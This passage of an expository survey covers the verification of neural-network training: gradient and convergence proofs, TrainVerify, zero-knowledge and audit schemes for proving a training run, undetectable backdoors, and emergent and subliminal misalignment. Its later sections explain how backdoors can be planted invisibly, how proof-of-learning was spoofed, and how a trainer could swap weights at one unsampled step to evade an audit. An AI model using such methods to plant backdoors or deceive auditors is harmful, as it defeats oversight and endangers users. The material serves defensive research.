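The hard part of the general theorem is combining the rules. When several later operations use the same value, backpropagation must add the gradient contributions from each. For x·x at x = 3, each of the two uses of x contributes 3, so the gradient is 6. Code that overwrites the first contribution with the second returns 3. That gradient has the right sign, so gradient descent would still reduce the loss, but more slowly. TorchLean's *Autograd Proofs* justifies proving such formulas by noting that a program can run without error and return a subtly wrong gradient.

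ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with 0, has no derivative at exactly 0. The theorem needs extra conditions there, while the code uses a fixed convention.

The proof is about real numbers, but *TorchLean* also defines 32-bit floating-point arithmetic bit by bit inside Lean, so that people can state theorems about rounded computations. Running a program in that arithmetic is slow. In one experiment on a neural controller, a step took about 1,212 seconds, compared with about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. Users can run the operations on a GPU for speed, but the proof doesn't cover the GPU routines, so users have to assume that these match the formal definitions, which they can test. According to TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the project still divides the work this way, with the backward pass written in Lean and the GPU operations coming from LibTorch,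 PyTorch's underlying library.

The online book *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* has machine-checked gradient proofs for most layers in current image and language models, including self-attention, the central operation of transformers. It separates these proofs from a weaker kind of assurance for the automatically generated code that runs on the GPU.

### What convergence means

Correct gradients don't guarantee that training makes progress. Convergence theorems address that question, and they concern the method and not the code. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) states the usual one for stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent with sampled gradients. Let f be the loss as a function of the weights. The assumptions are:

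- f never goes below some number f*;
- f is L-smooth, meaning that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L·d;
- at the current weights, the sampled gradient is unbiased;
- its average squared error is at most σ²;
- the learning rate η is at most 1/L.

Then over T steps,

average of E‖∇f(Wₜ)‖² ≤ 2(f(W₀) − f*)/(ηT) + Lησ²

The left-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the steps and over the random choices. The first term on the right shrinks as training goes on. The second comes from the noise in the gradients and shrinks only if the learning rate does. If L, σ² and f(W₀) − f* are all 1 and T is 10,000, the best fixed learning rate is about 0.014 and the bound is about 0.028. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

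"Convergence" here means that the gradient becomes small. If the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), a zero gradient means that the loss is as low as it can be. Neural network losses aren't convex. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w and then by v, trained to output 1 when the input is 1, has the loss (w·v − 1)². If both weights start at 0, both gradients are 0, so training never changes the weights. This meets the definition of convergence, even though the loss stays at 1 and w = v = 1 would bring it to 0.

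This tiny network also breaks the assumption that a single L works for all weights, because the curvature of its loss in w is 2v², which has no upper limit. Anyone applying the theorem first has to show that the weights stay within some range. The assumption of unbiased gradients can fail too. Certigrad's theorem establishes this assumption for a model's own random choices, but the gradient also depends on how the code chooses training examples. Code that repeatedly goes through a shuffled data set uses each example once per pass, so the earlier batches in a pass determine the last one. Given those earlier batches, the last batch's gradient is not an unbiased sample, so such code needs a different theorem.

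The bound also isn't specific to the weights that developers release. It is an average over all the steps, so some step must do at least as well as the average, but it need not be the last one. Even when the loss is convex, as in the two-weight model, reaching its minimum can leave a lot undecided.

Proof assistants have now checked many convergence theorems. *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean* (2026) covers gradient descent that searches for a good step size at each step. It proves that the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero, but not that the weights reach a minimum. The largest collection is in *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026), which used language models to turn published algorithms and their proofs into Lean. Its 33 completed developments total 490,693 lines of Lean and include STORM, SPIDER and PAGE, three variants of stochastic gradient descent for non-convex losses.

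The work found 28 errors in the published sources, affecting 22 of the 33 developments. They included wrong formulas, gaps in proofs, and mismatches between the algorithm and its analysis. One concerns sharpness-aware minimisation, a popular method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Its theorem about performance on new data assumes that random changes of a certain size don't lower the loss on average, but the proof applies the assumption to smaller changes. Wang and colleagues give a loss function for which this step fails. The loss is 0.4 at the chosen weight and averages 0.473 after the larger changes, but 0.382 after the smaller ones. They repaired the theorem by assuming what the proof needs. A theorem about the method is a premise of the basic inference, so an error rate like this is a good reason to check the theorem by machine as well as the code.

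Connecting a checked theorem to running code takes separate work. In a Lean forum thread, Vergo (2026) described a Lean program that trains a network to recognise handwritten digits. Vergo tried to add convergence theorems from an existing library, which might have replaced three or four unproved assumptions, but could not because the two projects needed different versions of Lean.

### TrainVerify

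None of these proofs covers dividing one model among thousands of GPUs, which is where most large-scale training code gets complicated. TrainVerify checks that step with a form of translation validation, applied to each division of the work that the software produces.

The logical graph describes one complete training step, including computing the loss and gradients and updating the weights, as if a single device with no resource limits carried it out. The framework nnScaler turns this into an execution plan, a second graph that specifies which GPU does what. A plan usually combines three methods. GPUs can hold copies of the model and process different examples (data parallelism), share the arithmetic inside a layer (tensor parallelism), or hold different layers (pipeline parallelism).

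Suppose a layer computes 1·3 + 2·4 = 11, and the plan gives one product to each of two GPUs, which get 3 and 8. The plan then needs an operation called all-reduce, which adds the GPUs' results and gives each GPU the sum. Without it, the GPUs continue with 3 and 8 instead of 11.

TrainVerify has to prove that no such mistake exists for any input. For each array of numbers t in the logical graph, the plan has pieces t₁, t₂ and so on, and the requirement is

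t(x) = t₁(x) ⊕ t₂(x) ⊕ … for every input x

Here ⊕ means adding the pieces, joining them end to end, or checking that they are identical copies, depending on how the plan divided t. A record called the lineage tracks which applies. TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and gives the resulting equations to an SMT solver.

The equations for a whole language model would be far too large, so Lu and colleagues reduce them in two ways. They first cut both graphs into matching stages. If each stage of the plan gives the same output as its logical counterpart whenever their inputs agree, the chained stages also agree. The solver can therefore handle each stage separately, and many at once.

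Multiplying two large matrices applies one formula to many rows and columns, so most of the checks repeat each other. TrainVerify therefore shrinks the arrays, keeping the number of dimensions but cutting their sizes, often to 2. Lu and colleagues prove that equality for the small arrays implies equality for the full-sized ones. The proof relies on the operations using inputs in a regular pattern. If output number i uses input number m·i + c, the cases i = 0 and i = 1 determine m and c, and therefore every other case. A size of 1 would not determine both, and it would also reduce a sum to a single term, hiding a missing addition. Operations without this regularity, such as looking up a word in a table, needed separate treatment.

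Lu and colleagues tested the system on plans for two families of models:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 |

Verification ran on one machine with 32 processor cores, and half a day is short compared with the weeks or months that such training takes. nnScaler generated these plans for the published architectures, and they are not the plans that Meta and DeepSeek used to train their models. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from their survey, and TrainVerify caught each one within a minute. It also found new faults in nnScaler. In one, the plan divided a text among GPUs but not the table of word positions, so each GPU treated its part as the beginning of the text.

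### What TrainVerify assumes

The equality holds for real numbers, so it does not account for rounding. *Plumbline* gives an example of how much rounding can matter. Some training code saves memory by storing weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, in which the numbers next to 0.02 are about 0.0001 away. If a step should change a weight of 0.02 by 0.000005, the result rounds back to the old value. In one run, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed stayed the same, while the loss looked normal. Both of TrainVerify's graphs would represent that update as an ordinary addition.

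TrainVerify also assumes that the GPUs carry out the plan. It doesn't check the routines that multiply matrices or send data between GPUs, and it treats the optimiser as a simple update on each device. Lu and colleagues list errors in managing memory buffers as out of scope.

Finally, the logical graph is the specification, so a mistake in it passes the check. The transposed matrices in gpt-oss-20b would also pass, because the theorem covers what a training step does with any weights, including weights that were loaded wrongly. Lu and colleagues get the logical graph by using nnScaler to generate a plan for one GPU, so an error in how nnScaler reads the model's code could appear in both graphs. Wen and colleagues raise this problem for tools that compare one version of a framework's code with another, and take their own references from the model's official release instead. Their method tests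 only particular cases, but it can find errors that TrainVerify would accept. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of proving that implementations of one model in different frameworks agree.

### How much of the inference this supplies

Certigrad, *TorchLean* and TrainVerify all provide evidence for correct implementation. In principle, their results could be combined to show that the gradients are correct for the logical model and that the parallel plan computes the same thing as that model. Nobody has yet combined them into one proof about a single training program. Such a proof would still not establish correct implementation, because it would concern exact arithmetic and miss errors such as the overflow in the clipping example.

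The convergence proofs give a theorem about the method, in which the property P is that gradients are small on average. Proving a property that users care about, such as robustness, would require a different theorem about the same method. Without one, proving the code correct only establishes that the weights are what the method prescribes. A correct implementation will therefore learn a backdoor from poisoned data if the method on paper does.

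None of these proofs shows that a particular file W* came from the verified code. A developer could verify one program and run another, or run the verified program on different data, so showing that the developer ran the verified program on the specified data takes separate evidence.

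## What a proof that the run followed its declared procedure says about the weights

To apply a theorem about the method to a particular file W*, someone has to show that the run was faithful, meaning that W* = Train(C, D, s, o) for the declared code, data, seed and order of arithmetic. Developers usually keep the data and the weights secret, and much of the research is therefore about producing evidence that doesn't reveal them.

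### The statement to prove

A trainer can refer to a secret file by publishing a commitment to it. Trainers usually do this with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, and nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string. To commit to eight documents, the trainer hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single string is left, called the Merkle root. The trainer can later show that a document was among the eight by revealing it along with three other hashes, because anyone can recompute the root from the document and those hashes. With a billion documents, the same check takes 30 hashes.

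Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define the statement for a training algorithm that takes only a data set. With a seed and an order of arithmetic added, it becomes:

the trainer knows W, D and s such that c_W = Com(W), c_D = Com(D), c_s = Com(s) and W = Train(C, D, s, o)

Here Com produces a commitment, and everyone can see the code C and the three commitments. A proof system for this statement needs three properties. An honest trainer can always convince the checker (completeness), a trainer without such W, D and s almost never can (soundness), and the checker learns nothing about the secret files except that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

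The statement covers only the files the trainer committed to. Someone who sees c_D learns that the weights came from one fixed data set, but not what is in it. The commitment c_s likewise fixes the seed without showing how the trainer chose it.

### Repeating part of the run

The most direct check is to repeat the computation. An auditor who has the code, the data, the seed and the complete training state saved after step t can run the next step and compare the result with what the trainer saved. Repeating the whole run takes as much compute as the original training, so auditors would normally repeat only a sample of steps.

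Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed an early version, proof-of-learning, in 2021. The trainer saved intermediate weights, and the auditor reran some of the training between them. Because GPUs do not reproduce each other's results exactly, the auditor accepted any result close enough to the saved one. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues exploited this tolerance. They made up intermediate weights without doing the training, then altered the training examples slightly so that each rerun ended close enough to the next set of made-up weights. In 2023 a group including several of the original proposers published further attacks and concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without understanding deep-learning optimisation better.

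Bitwise reproducibility, which Gensyn achieved for OPEN-1B, removes the need for a tolerance because the auditor can require every bit to match. But the auditor still needs access to the files. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that audits that repeat the training either expose private weights and data or need as much computing power as the original run.

### Signed statements

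*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a kind of evidence that requires far fewer resources. The developer signs a record of the data versions, code, software environment, training settings and hashed seeds, and binds it to the hash of the weights file. Before an organisation uses the model, a program checks the signature and the hash, then admits the model, blocks it or holds it for review.

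A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key made this statement about this exact file. It protects against someone swapping the file on its way to the user. But a developer who trained on one data set can sign a statement that names another, and the signature will still be valid. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors.

Hardware can sign in place of the developer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine. It can issue a certificate that a given output came from running a given program on a given input (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). A dishonest developer would have to break the chip or extract its key to forge a certificate, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

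Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, argue that such hardware cannot by itself establish which data a developer used or whether the updates followed the rules. That is right if the protected hardware handles only part of the training, but it seems too strong if the hardware loads the data, hashes them and carries out every update itself.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

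A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require a trusted chip or an auditor with access to the files. The trainer writes the computation as a long list of equations called constraints, such as c = a × b for a multiplication, and commits to all the numbers in them. The proof system encodes the list so that even one false equation would make almost any random test fail, so the checker can run a few quick tests instead of checking every equation. But constructing the proof takes far more work than the original computation.

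The table gives published costs. Most come from a comparison by Liang and colleagues, who took them largely from the original papers.

| System | Model | What it proves | Time to construct the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | A whole training run | 10 minutes, plus 62 to commit |
| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | One training step | 882 seconds, plus 218 to commit |
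| ZKAudit (2024) | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | One training step | 328 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | Logistic regression, 41,000 weights | Training with a stated privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Language model with a small trainable add-on | One fine-tuning step | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | Language model, 13 billion weights, with an add-on | One fine-tuning step | About 250 seconds |
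| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | The score of finished weights on chosen texts | 41–59 seconds, plus 138–206 to commit |

Kaizen's proofs are 1.63 megabytes and take 0.13 seconds to check, but generating them takes 882 seconds per training step for a model with less than 1% as many weights as OPEN-1B. At that rate, proving as many steps as OPEN-1B took, about 85,000, would take almost two and a half years, even for the smaller model.

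VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning work on language models because they prove much less. Both use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Such a proof shows how the additional weights were produced from the starting model, but not where the starting model came from. A thousand steps at VeriLoRA's speed would take about three days. Akgül and colleagues' figures for Verifiable Fine-Tuning deserve some caution because long passages of their paper cover unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing.

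zkLLMPoT has "proof of training" in its full title, but it proves a different statement. The trainer commits to finished weights W, the auditor then chooses a set of texts S, and the trainer proves that

v = L(f(W, S))

where f is the model's computation and L is a score that the auditor chose earlier, such as prediction error. No gradient or update appears in this equation, so weights that came from other data, or from no training at all, could pass. The proof therefore gives no evidence of a faithful run. What it does establish is a property of the weights, namely their score on those texts, and the trainer cannot tune the model to the texts because the commitment comes first. The times are also sums of separate measurements on artificial inputs, not the time for one complete proof.

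ZKBoost does prove the training relation, but for XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Melissaris and colleagues found that the checker does not have to repeat the search for good trees, because the finished trees contain every split the algorithm chose. The proof only has to show that each split was the best one available, and it can treat many trees in parallel. A finished neural network contains no such record, so the trainer has to save or recompute the intermediate weights to prove anything about them.

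### Exact proofs about rounded arithmetic

Most of these systems do not prove the computation that a GPU normally performs. Efficient proof systems work in a finite field, typically the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, with results wrapping round at p. Addition in a finite field is exact, so it gives the same result in any order, unlike the floating-point addition used in training.

Freivalds' algorithm, a standard way to check matrix multiplication, shows why this causes trouble. To check that C = A·B, one picks a random vector r and tests whether A·(B·r) = C·r, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B again. In a finite field, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Now take a machine that keeps three decimal digits, and let

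A = (1, 1), B = [1230, 4; 0, 4], r = (1, 1)

The correct product is C = (1230, 8), with no rounding. Then C·r is 1238, which rounds to 1240. But B·r is (1234, 4), which rounds to (1230, 4), so A·(B·r) is 1234, which rounds to 1230. Because 1240 and 1230 differ, the test rejects C even though it is correct.

The usual solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each value as a whole number of small units instead of as a floating-point number. The proof then concerns a fixed-point run. If the trainer trains in fixed point and releases the resulting weights, the proof fully applies to them. Melissaris and colleagues did this for XGBoost and stayed within 1% of the usual accuracy. If the trainer used ordinary GPU arithmetic, the fixed-point run would generally end with different weights, and the proof would not be about W*.

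A dishonest trainer can also exploit wrapping round. With p = 101, 60 + 60 becomes 19, so a value that should be too large can look small. Melissaris and colleagues found that earlier proofs of training and inference had gaps of this kind, and added checks that every intermediate value stays within its permitted range.

Another approach is to accept a small error. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, describe a protocol in which both sides round their numbers. Let y be the claimed result of a computation and C(x) the exact one. For two thresholds Δ₀ < Δ, the checker always accepts an honest prover if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, and with high probability rejects any prover if |y − C(x)| > Δ. The protocol guarantees neither outcome if the error falls between the thresholds.

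The protocol works backwards through the computation, reducing a claim about each layer to a claim about the one before. In exact arithmetic, a false claim almost always leads to another false claim. If the checks allow a tolerance, however, a dishonest prover can shrink the error a little at every stage until it is small enough to pass. Dor Bitan and colleagues bounded this shrinkage in 2025 for a simpler protocol that checks large sums. Das and colleagues extended the result to layered computations made of additions and multiplications by setting the tolerance for the final check first and working back to the earlier ones.

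Nobody has applied this to a training run, and it may not work for a whole run at once. Rounding errors early in training can lead to quite different final weights, so an honest W* may be far from what exact arithmetic would produce. One could instead prove that each step was approximately right, but a dishonest trainer could then use the allowed error to push the weights slightly in a chosen direction at every step, as in the attacks on proof-of-learning.

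### A design for frontier pre-training

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to prove the actual floating-point computation for the largest models, for use in international agreements. They estimated that special verification chips would take six to ten years to develop. Such chips would also require rival states to trust a handful of manufacturers. According to an earlier estimate they cite, zero-knowledge proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. Their design avoids most of that computation by proving only samples.

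It covers pre-training, the long initial phase in which a language model learns from a large body of text, and works as follows:

1. The trainer commits to the data set, the initial weights and a specification of one training step. The specification lists every operation, the rounding rules, the order of additions and the seed, and it stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The trainer runs one step on them and proves the result, which shows that the specification describes something the trainer can actually run.
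3. At every training step, the GPUs hash six arrays of numbers per layer. The trainer publishes the hashes in a chain, so that nobody can alter an early entry without changing all the later ones.
4. A device that belongs to the auditor hashes the traffic between machines. Without it, the trainer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.
5. The auditor challenges randomly chosen parts of the run. The trainer reloads the saved weights, repeats the computation, and proves that sampled numbers match the published hashes and follow from the specification.

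The auditor commits to the random choice of challenges before training and reveals it only after the chain is complete. A trainer who knew the choice in advance could cheat on any part of the run that would not be challenged.

The proof handles floating point by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and expressing the rounding rule as constraints. One multiplication followed by one addition takes about 90 constraints, so proving every operation in one step of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸. Instead, the proof recomputes 4,605 random entries of a typical matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling cuts the total to about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints.

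The trainer has to reproduce the challenged numbers exactly, so the training must be deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of making it deterministic, but they calculated most of their other figures.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from determinism, texts of 2,048 tokens | 1.6% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| The same, 4,096 tokens | 3.9% | Measured |
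| The same, 8,192 tokens | 8.2% | Measured |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an improved program |
| Proof of one full step, 405 billion weights | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Estimated |
| A mixed set of challenges for a 100,000-step run | About $326,000 | Estimated |
| Time until a working proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

From these they estimate a total slowdown of 2–10% for a model with 405 billion weights. The estimate reuses determinism measurements from a model about 58 times smaller, and it assumes that individual matrix multiplications are not split among GPUs, although large runs often split them. The deterministic settings they tested reduced the communication speed of the operation that combines the split results by 64% or 89%. They propose a special routine to avoid this loss, but have not built it.

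Storage also limits the audit. One copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and keeping one from every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. A trainer who keeps fewer copies must either answer challenges before deleting the files or be able to recreate any step exactly from saved checkpoints.

The basic design leaves out:

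- mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token;
- reinforcement learning after pre-training;
- runs spread over several data centres;
- traffic between GPUs inside one machine;
- the origin of the initial weights.

Many current language models have a mixture-of-experts architecture. Developers also commonly apply reinforcement learning before release, so a proof of pre-training alone would not cover the weights people use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect hardware faults to cause 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and an auditor cannot tell a single such error from deliberate tampering. Nobody had yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's gradient computation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The researchers call this the riskiest part of the plan because an obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

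### What sampling can miss

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues distinguish the full training relation, which requires every step to follow the specification, from their protocol's check, which covers only sampled steps. If 1% of the steps are wrong, an auditor who samples 1,000 steps has about a 0.004% chance of missing all the wrong ones. But if only one step in a 100,000-step run is wrong, an auditor who samples 1,000 has only a 1% chance of finding it.

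If even one step departs from the specification, the training method is no longer enough to infer what the final weights are like. A trainer could prepare a different model elsewhere, substitute its weights at a single step, and train honestly before and after. Almost the whole run would follow the specification, but most of W*'s behaviour would come from the substituted weights. Proving every step would prevent this, but at $14,000 per step, proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, compared with about $100 million for the run itself.

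Sampling works much better for rules about the amount of computation, because breaking them affects many steps. Suppose a trainer secretly uses ten times as much data as declared. Nine steps in ten then use examples missing from the committed data set, so two random checks find one with 99% probability. The auditor's network device can count training steps, so it would reveal any extra ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to enforce a limit on computation would cost $15,000–25,000, compared with $7–14 million for 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges.

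Because the specification is secret, the auditor knows that the sampled steps followed some fixed procedure, but not which one. To apply a theorem about a known method, the auditor would need a further proof that the hidden specification describes that method. The design allows for some proofs of this kind, such as a proof that the procedure includes no reinforcement learning.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

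*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest known reason for an auditor to require proof of the training run, despite the effort involved, rather than just examine the finished weights. It also shows where such a proof can fail.

Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company might have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it, and could then sell that method to applicants.

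For a classifier that answers −1 or 1, they define a backdoor as two efficient algorithms. Backdoor takes the training data and returns a model h̃ together with a secret key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

In words, anyone with the key can reverse the model's answer by changing the input slightly. Let h be a model from the honest training algorithm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution and every efficient algorithm A that tries to tell the models apart,

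|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| is negligible

"Efficient" means that A's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. In the strongest version, called white-box undetectability, A receives the complete model, including its weights.

The main theorem concerns a method called random Fourier features. Its models have the form

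h(x) = sign(w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)))

The method draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only w₁ to wₘ. The theorem is that if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, this method has a white-box undetectable backdoor for any data distribution. For inputs with d coordinates and any ε > 0, the attacker can arrange to change at most d^ε coordinates. With a million coordinates and ε = ¼, that is about 32.

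The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and interferes only with the random numbers. Even an inspector who sees those numbers and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. This result assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, which is reasonable because much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the same kind of assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a simple network with random ReLU units, under a different assumption.

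Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about finished weights. Suppose an ideal training method always produced models whose answers no small change to the input could reverse, and a backdoored version of it produced fragile models that no efficient test could tell apart from the honest ones. Then no efficient test for robustness could pass every honest model and fail every fragile one.

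### Why the seed needs its own evidence

In this attack the code is correct, the data are not poisoned and the run follows the declared procedure. If a zero-knowledge proof that W = Train(C, D, s, o) let the trainer supply whatever random numbers it chose, the proof would be valid and the model would still have the backdoor. The frontier design has this gap, because the trainer commits to the initial weights without proving how they were generated. The gap does not show that the attack would work there, because the theorem does not cover ordinary pre-training.

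Now suppose the auditor has a proof of every step and also knows that the random numbers were truly random. Then the model came from the honest method, and the trainer had no opportunity to plant this backdoor. No efficient examination of the weights could have established that. A proof of the run would also rule out another attack from the same paper, which works on any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks part of the input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input that triggers the component, even with the full weights. Honest training would not produce such a component, so the attacker could not prove that the model came from honest training.

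The proof rules out only interference with the run. If small changes can already reverse the answers of honestly trained models, they can also reverse this model's answers. A backdoor that comes from the training data would also remain.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it sampled them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. A simple method in which the trainer and auditor generate the seed jointly also keeps it secret from the auditor. The trainer commits to a number, say 417, the auditor then announces another, say 880, and the seed is the last three digits of their sum, 297. Real seeds would be much longer. The trainer cannot steer the result, because it committed to its number first. Its number stays hidden, so the auditor does not learn the seed, and a zero-knowledge proof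 can show that the run used the correct seed.

The trainer could still work out the seed, dislike it and abandon the run. With enough attempts, the trainer could search for a bad seed this way, so the auditor has to record every attempt and treat an abandoned one as a failure. A fixed public random-number generator also helps, because the attack requires the trainer to choose the random numbers directly, and a trainer who can choose only a short seed is limited to the generator's outputs. With a sound generator, few if any seeds should give numbers that contain a usable backdoor.

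### Other remedies and their limits

A buyer who cannot get a proof of the run might train the model a little further, hoping to destroy any backdoor without having to find it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can fail completely, because they can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent never changes, whatever the loss function. Whether their random-feature backdoors can also be made to survive further training was an open question.

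Another idea is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This prevents changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise from having a large effect on the average. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding more noise to counter this makes the model less accurate.

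Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection method can detect backdoors for every training algorithm. They also conclude more broadly that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but for an inspector with full access to the weights, their theorems support this only for the two random-feature methods. In most networks, the weights start out random but gradient descent then changes all of them, and the paper leaves open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial weights would survive.

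Proving the run with trusted randomness is the most complete of these remedies, but the buyer must know which procedure the trainer should follow. It suits a bank that has chosen the algorithm and the data and pays only for computing power. Many buyers also pay for expertise and let the trainer choose the architecture, the training method and the data. A dishonest trainer could then build the backdoor into the procedure and still give a valid proof of having followed it.

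## Whether vetted data and written specifications determine what is learned

A proof of a faithful training run can tie a model's weights to one fixed data set. The model can still behave badly, even if an auditor has read every example in that data set and found nothing objectionable, and the developer has written a good description of how the model should behave and used it in training. Since 2021, researchers have found several ways this can happen even when the data and the description contain no mistakes.

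### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

Researchers first described the problem in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program called an agent so that its actions earn more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, described in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent learned to collect keys and open boxes with them. In the test setting it kept collecting keys competently, although most of them were no longer useful for opening boxes.

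*CoinRun* (2023) defines the problem with two reward functions, the intended one, R, and another, R′. The trained agent behaves as if maximising R′ everywhere, but this also maximises R only in the training environments. For example, suppose each box takes one key to open, R gives one point for each opened box, and R′ also gives a point for each key collected. If a level has 3 keys and 10 boxes, the best plan under both rewards is to collect all 3 keys and open 3 boxes. If it has 10 keys and 3 boxes, an agent that maximises R has no reason to collect more than 3 keys, while one that maximises R′ collects all 10.

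Every reward in training was correct, so checking the rewards could not have revealed the fault. This is underspecification again, with goals in place of individual predictions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to any kind of learning and excludes models that can't pursue the intended goal in the new setting. The distinction matters because making a model more capable usually helps with incompetence but can make a model with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

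### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also generalise far more broadly than their training examples suggest. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%.

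Anyone who read those data could have seen that the financial content was bad. Predicting what the model would learn from it would have been much harder, because "take foolish risks with money" and "give harmful answers in general" both fit the examples. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues limited the misalignment to the training topic by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. Without such a penalty, fine-tuning tends to produce broad misalignment.

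Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning adjusts very few parameters, but also that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The insecure-code experiments described earlier showed that the effect also varies between models and seeds. An auditor who finds a few thousand bad examples therefore can't be sure whether their effect will spread.

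### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data in which a reader can find no trace of it, whereas insecure code looks wrong to an expert. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and later published it in *Nature*. They used a teacher model to generate training data for a student model. EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* describes how they gave GPT-4.1 a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

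The researchers repeated the experiment with misaligned teachers. The students encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student derive from the same model, and a theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why. In its simplest form, both start from the weights W₀. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on its own task, to W₁ = W₀ − η·g, where g is the gradient of the task loss. The student then takes one step towards reproducing some output of the teacher, on an input that need have nothing to do with the task. Let J be the matrix that lists how fast each number in that output changes with each weight. For small steps, the teacher's output differs from the student's by −η·J·g, and gradient descent on half the squared difference moves the student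 by

Δ = −η²·Jᵀ·J·g

The student's loss on the teacher's task then changes by about

g·Δ = −η²·‖J·g‖²

A square is never negative, so to this approximation the step cannot make the student worse at the teacher's task, whatever the input, and it makes the student better unless J·g is zero.

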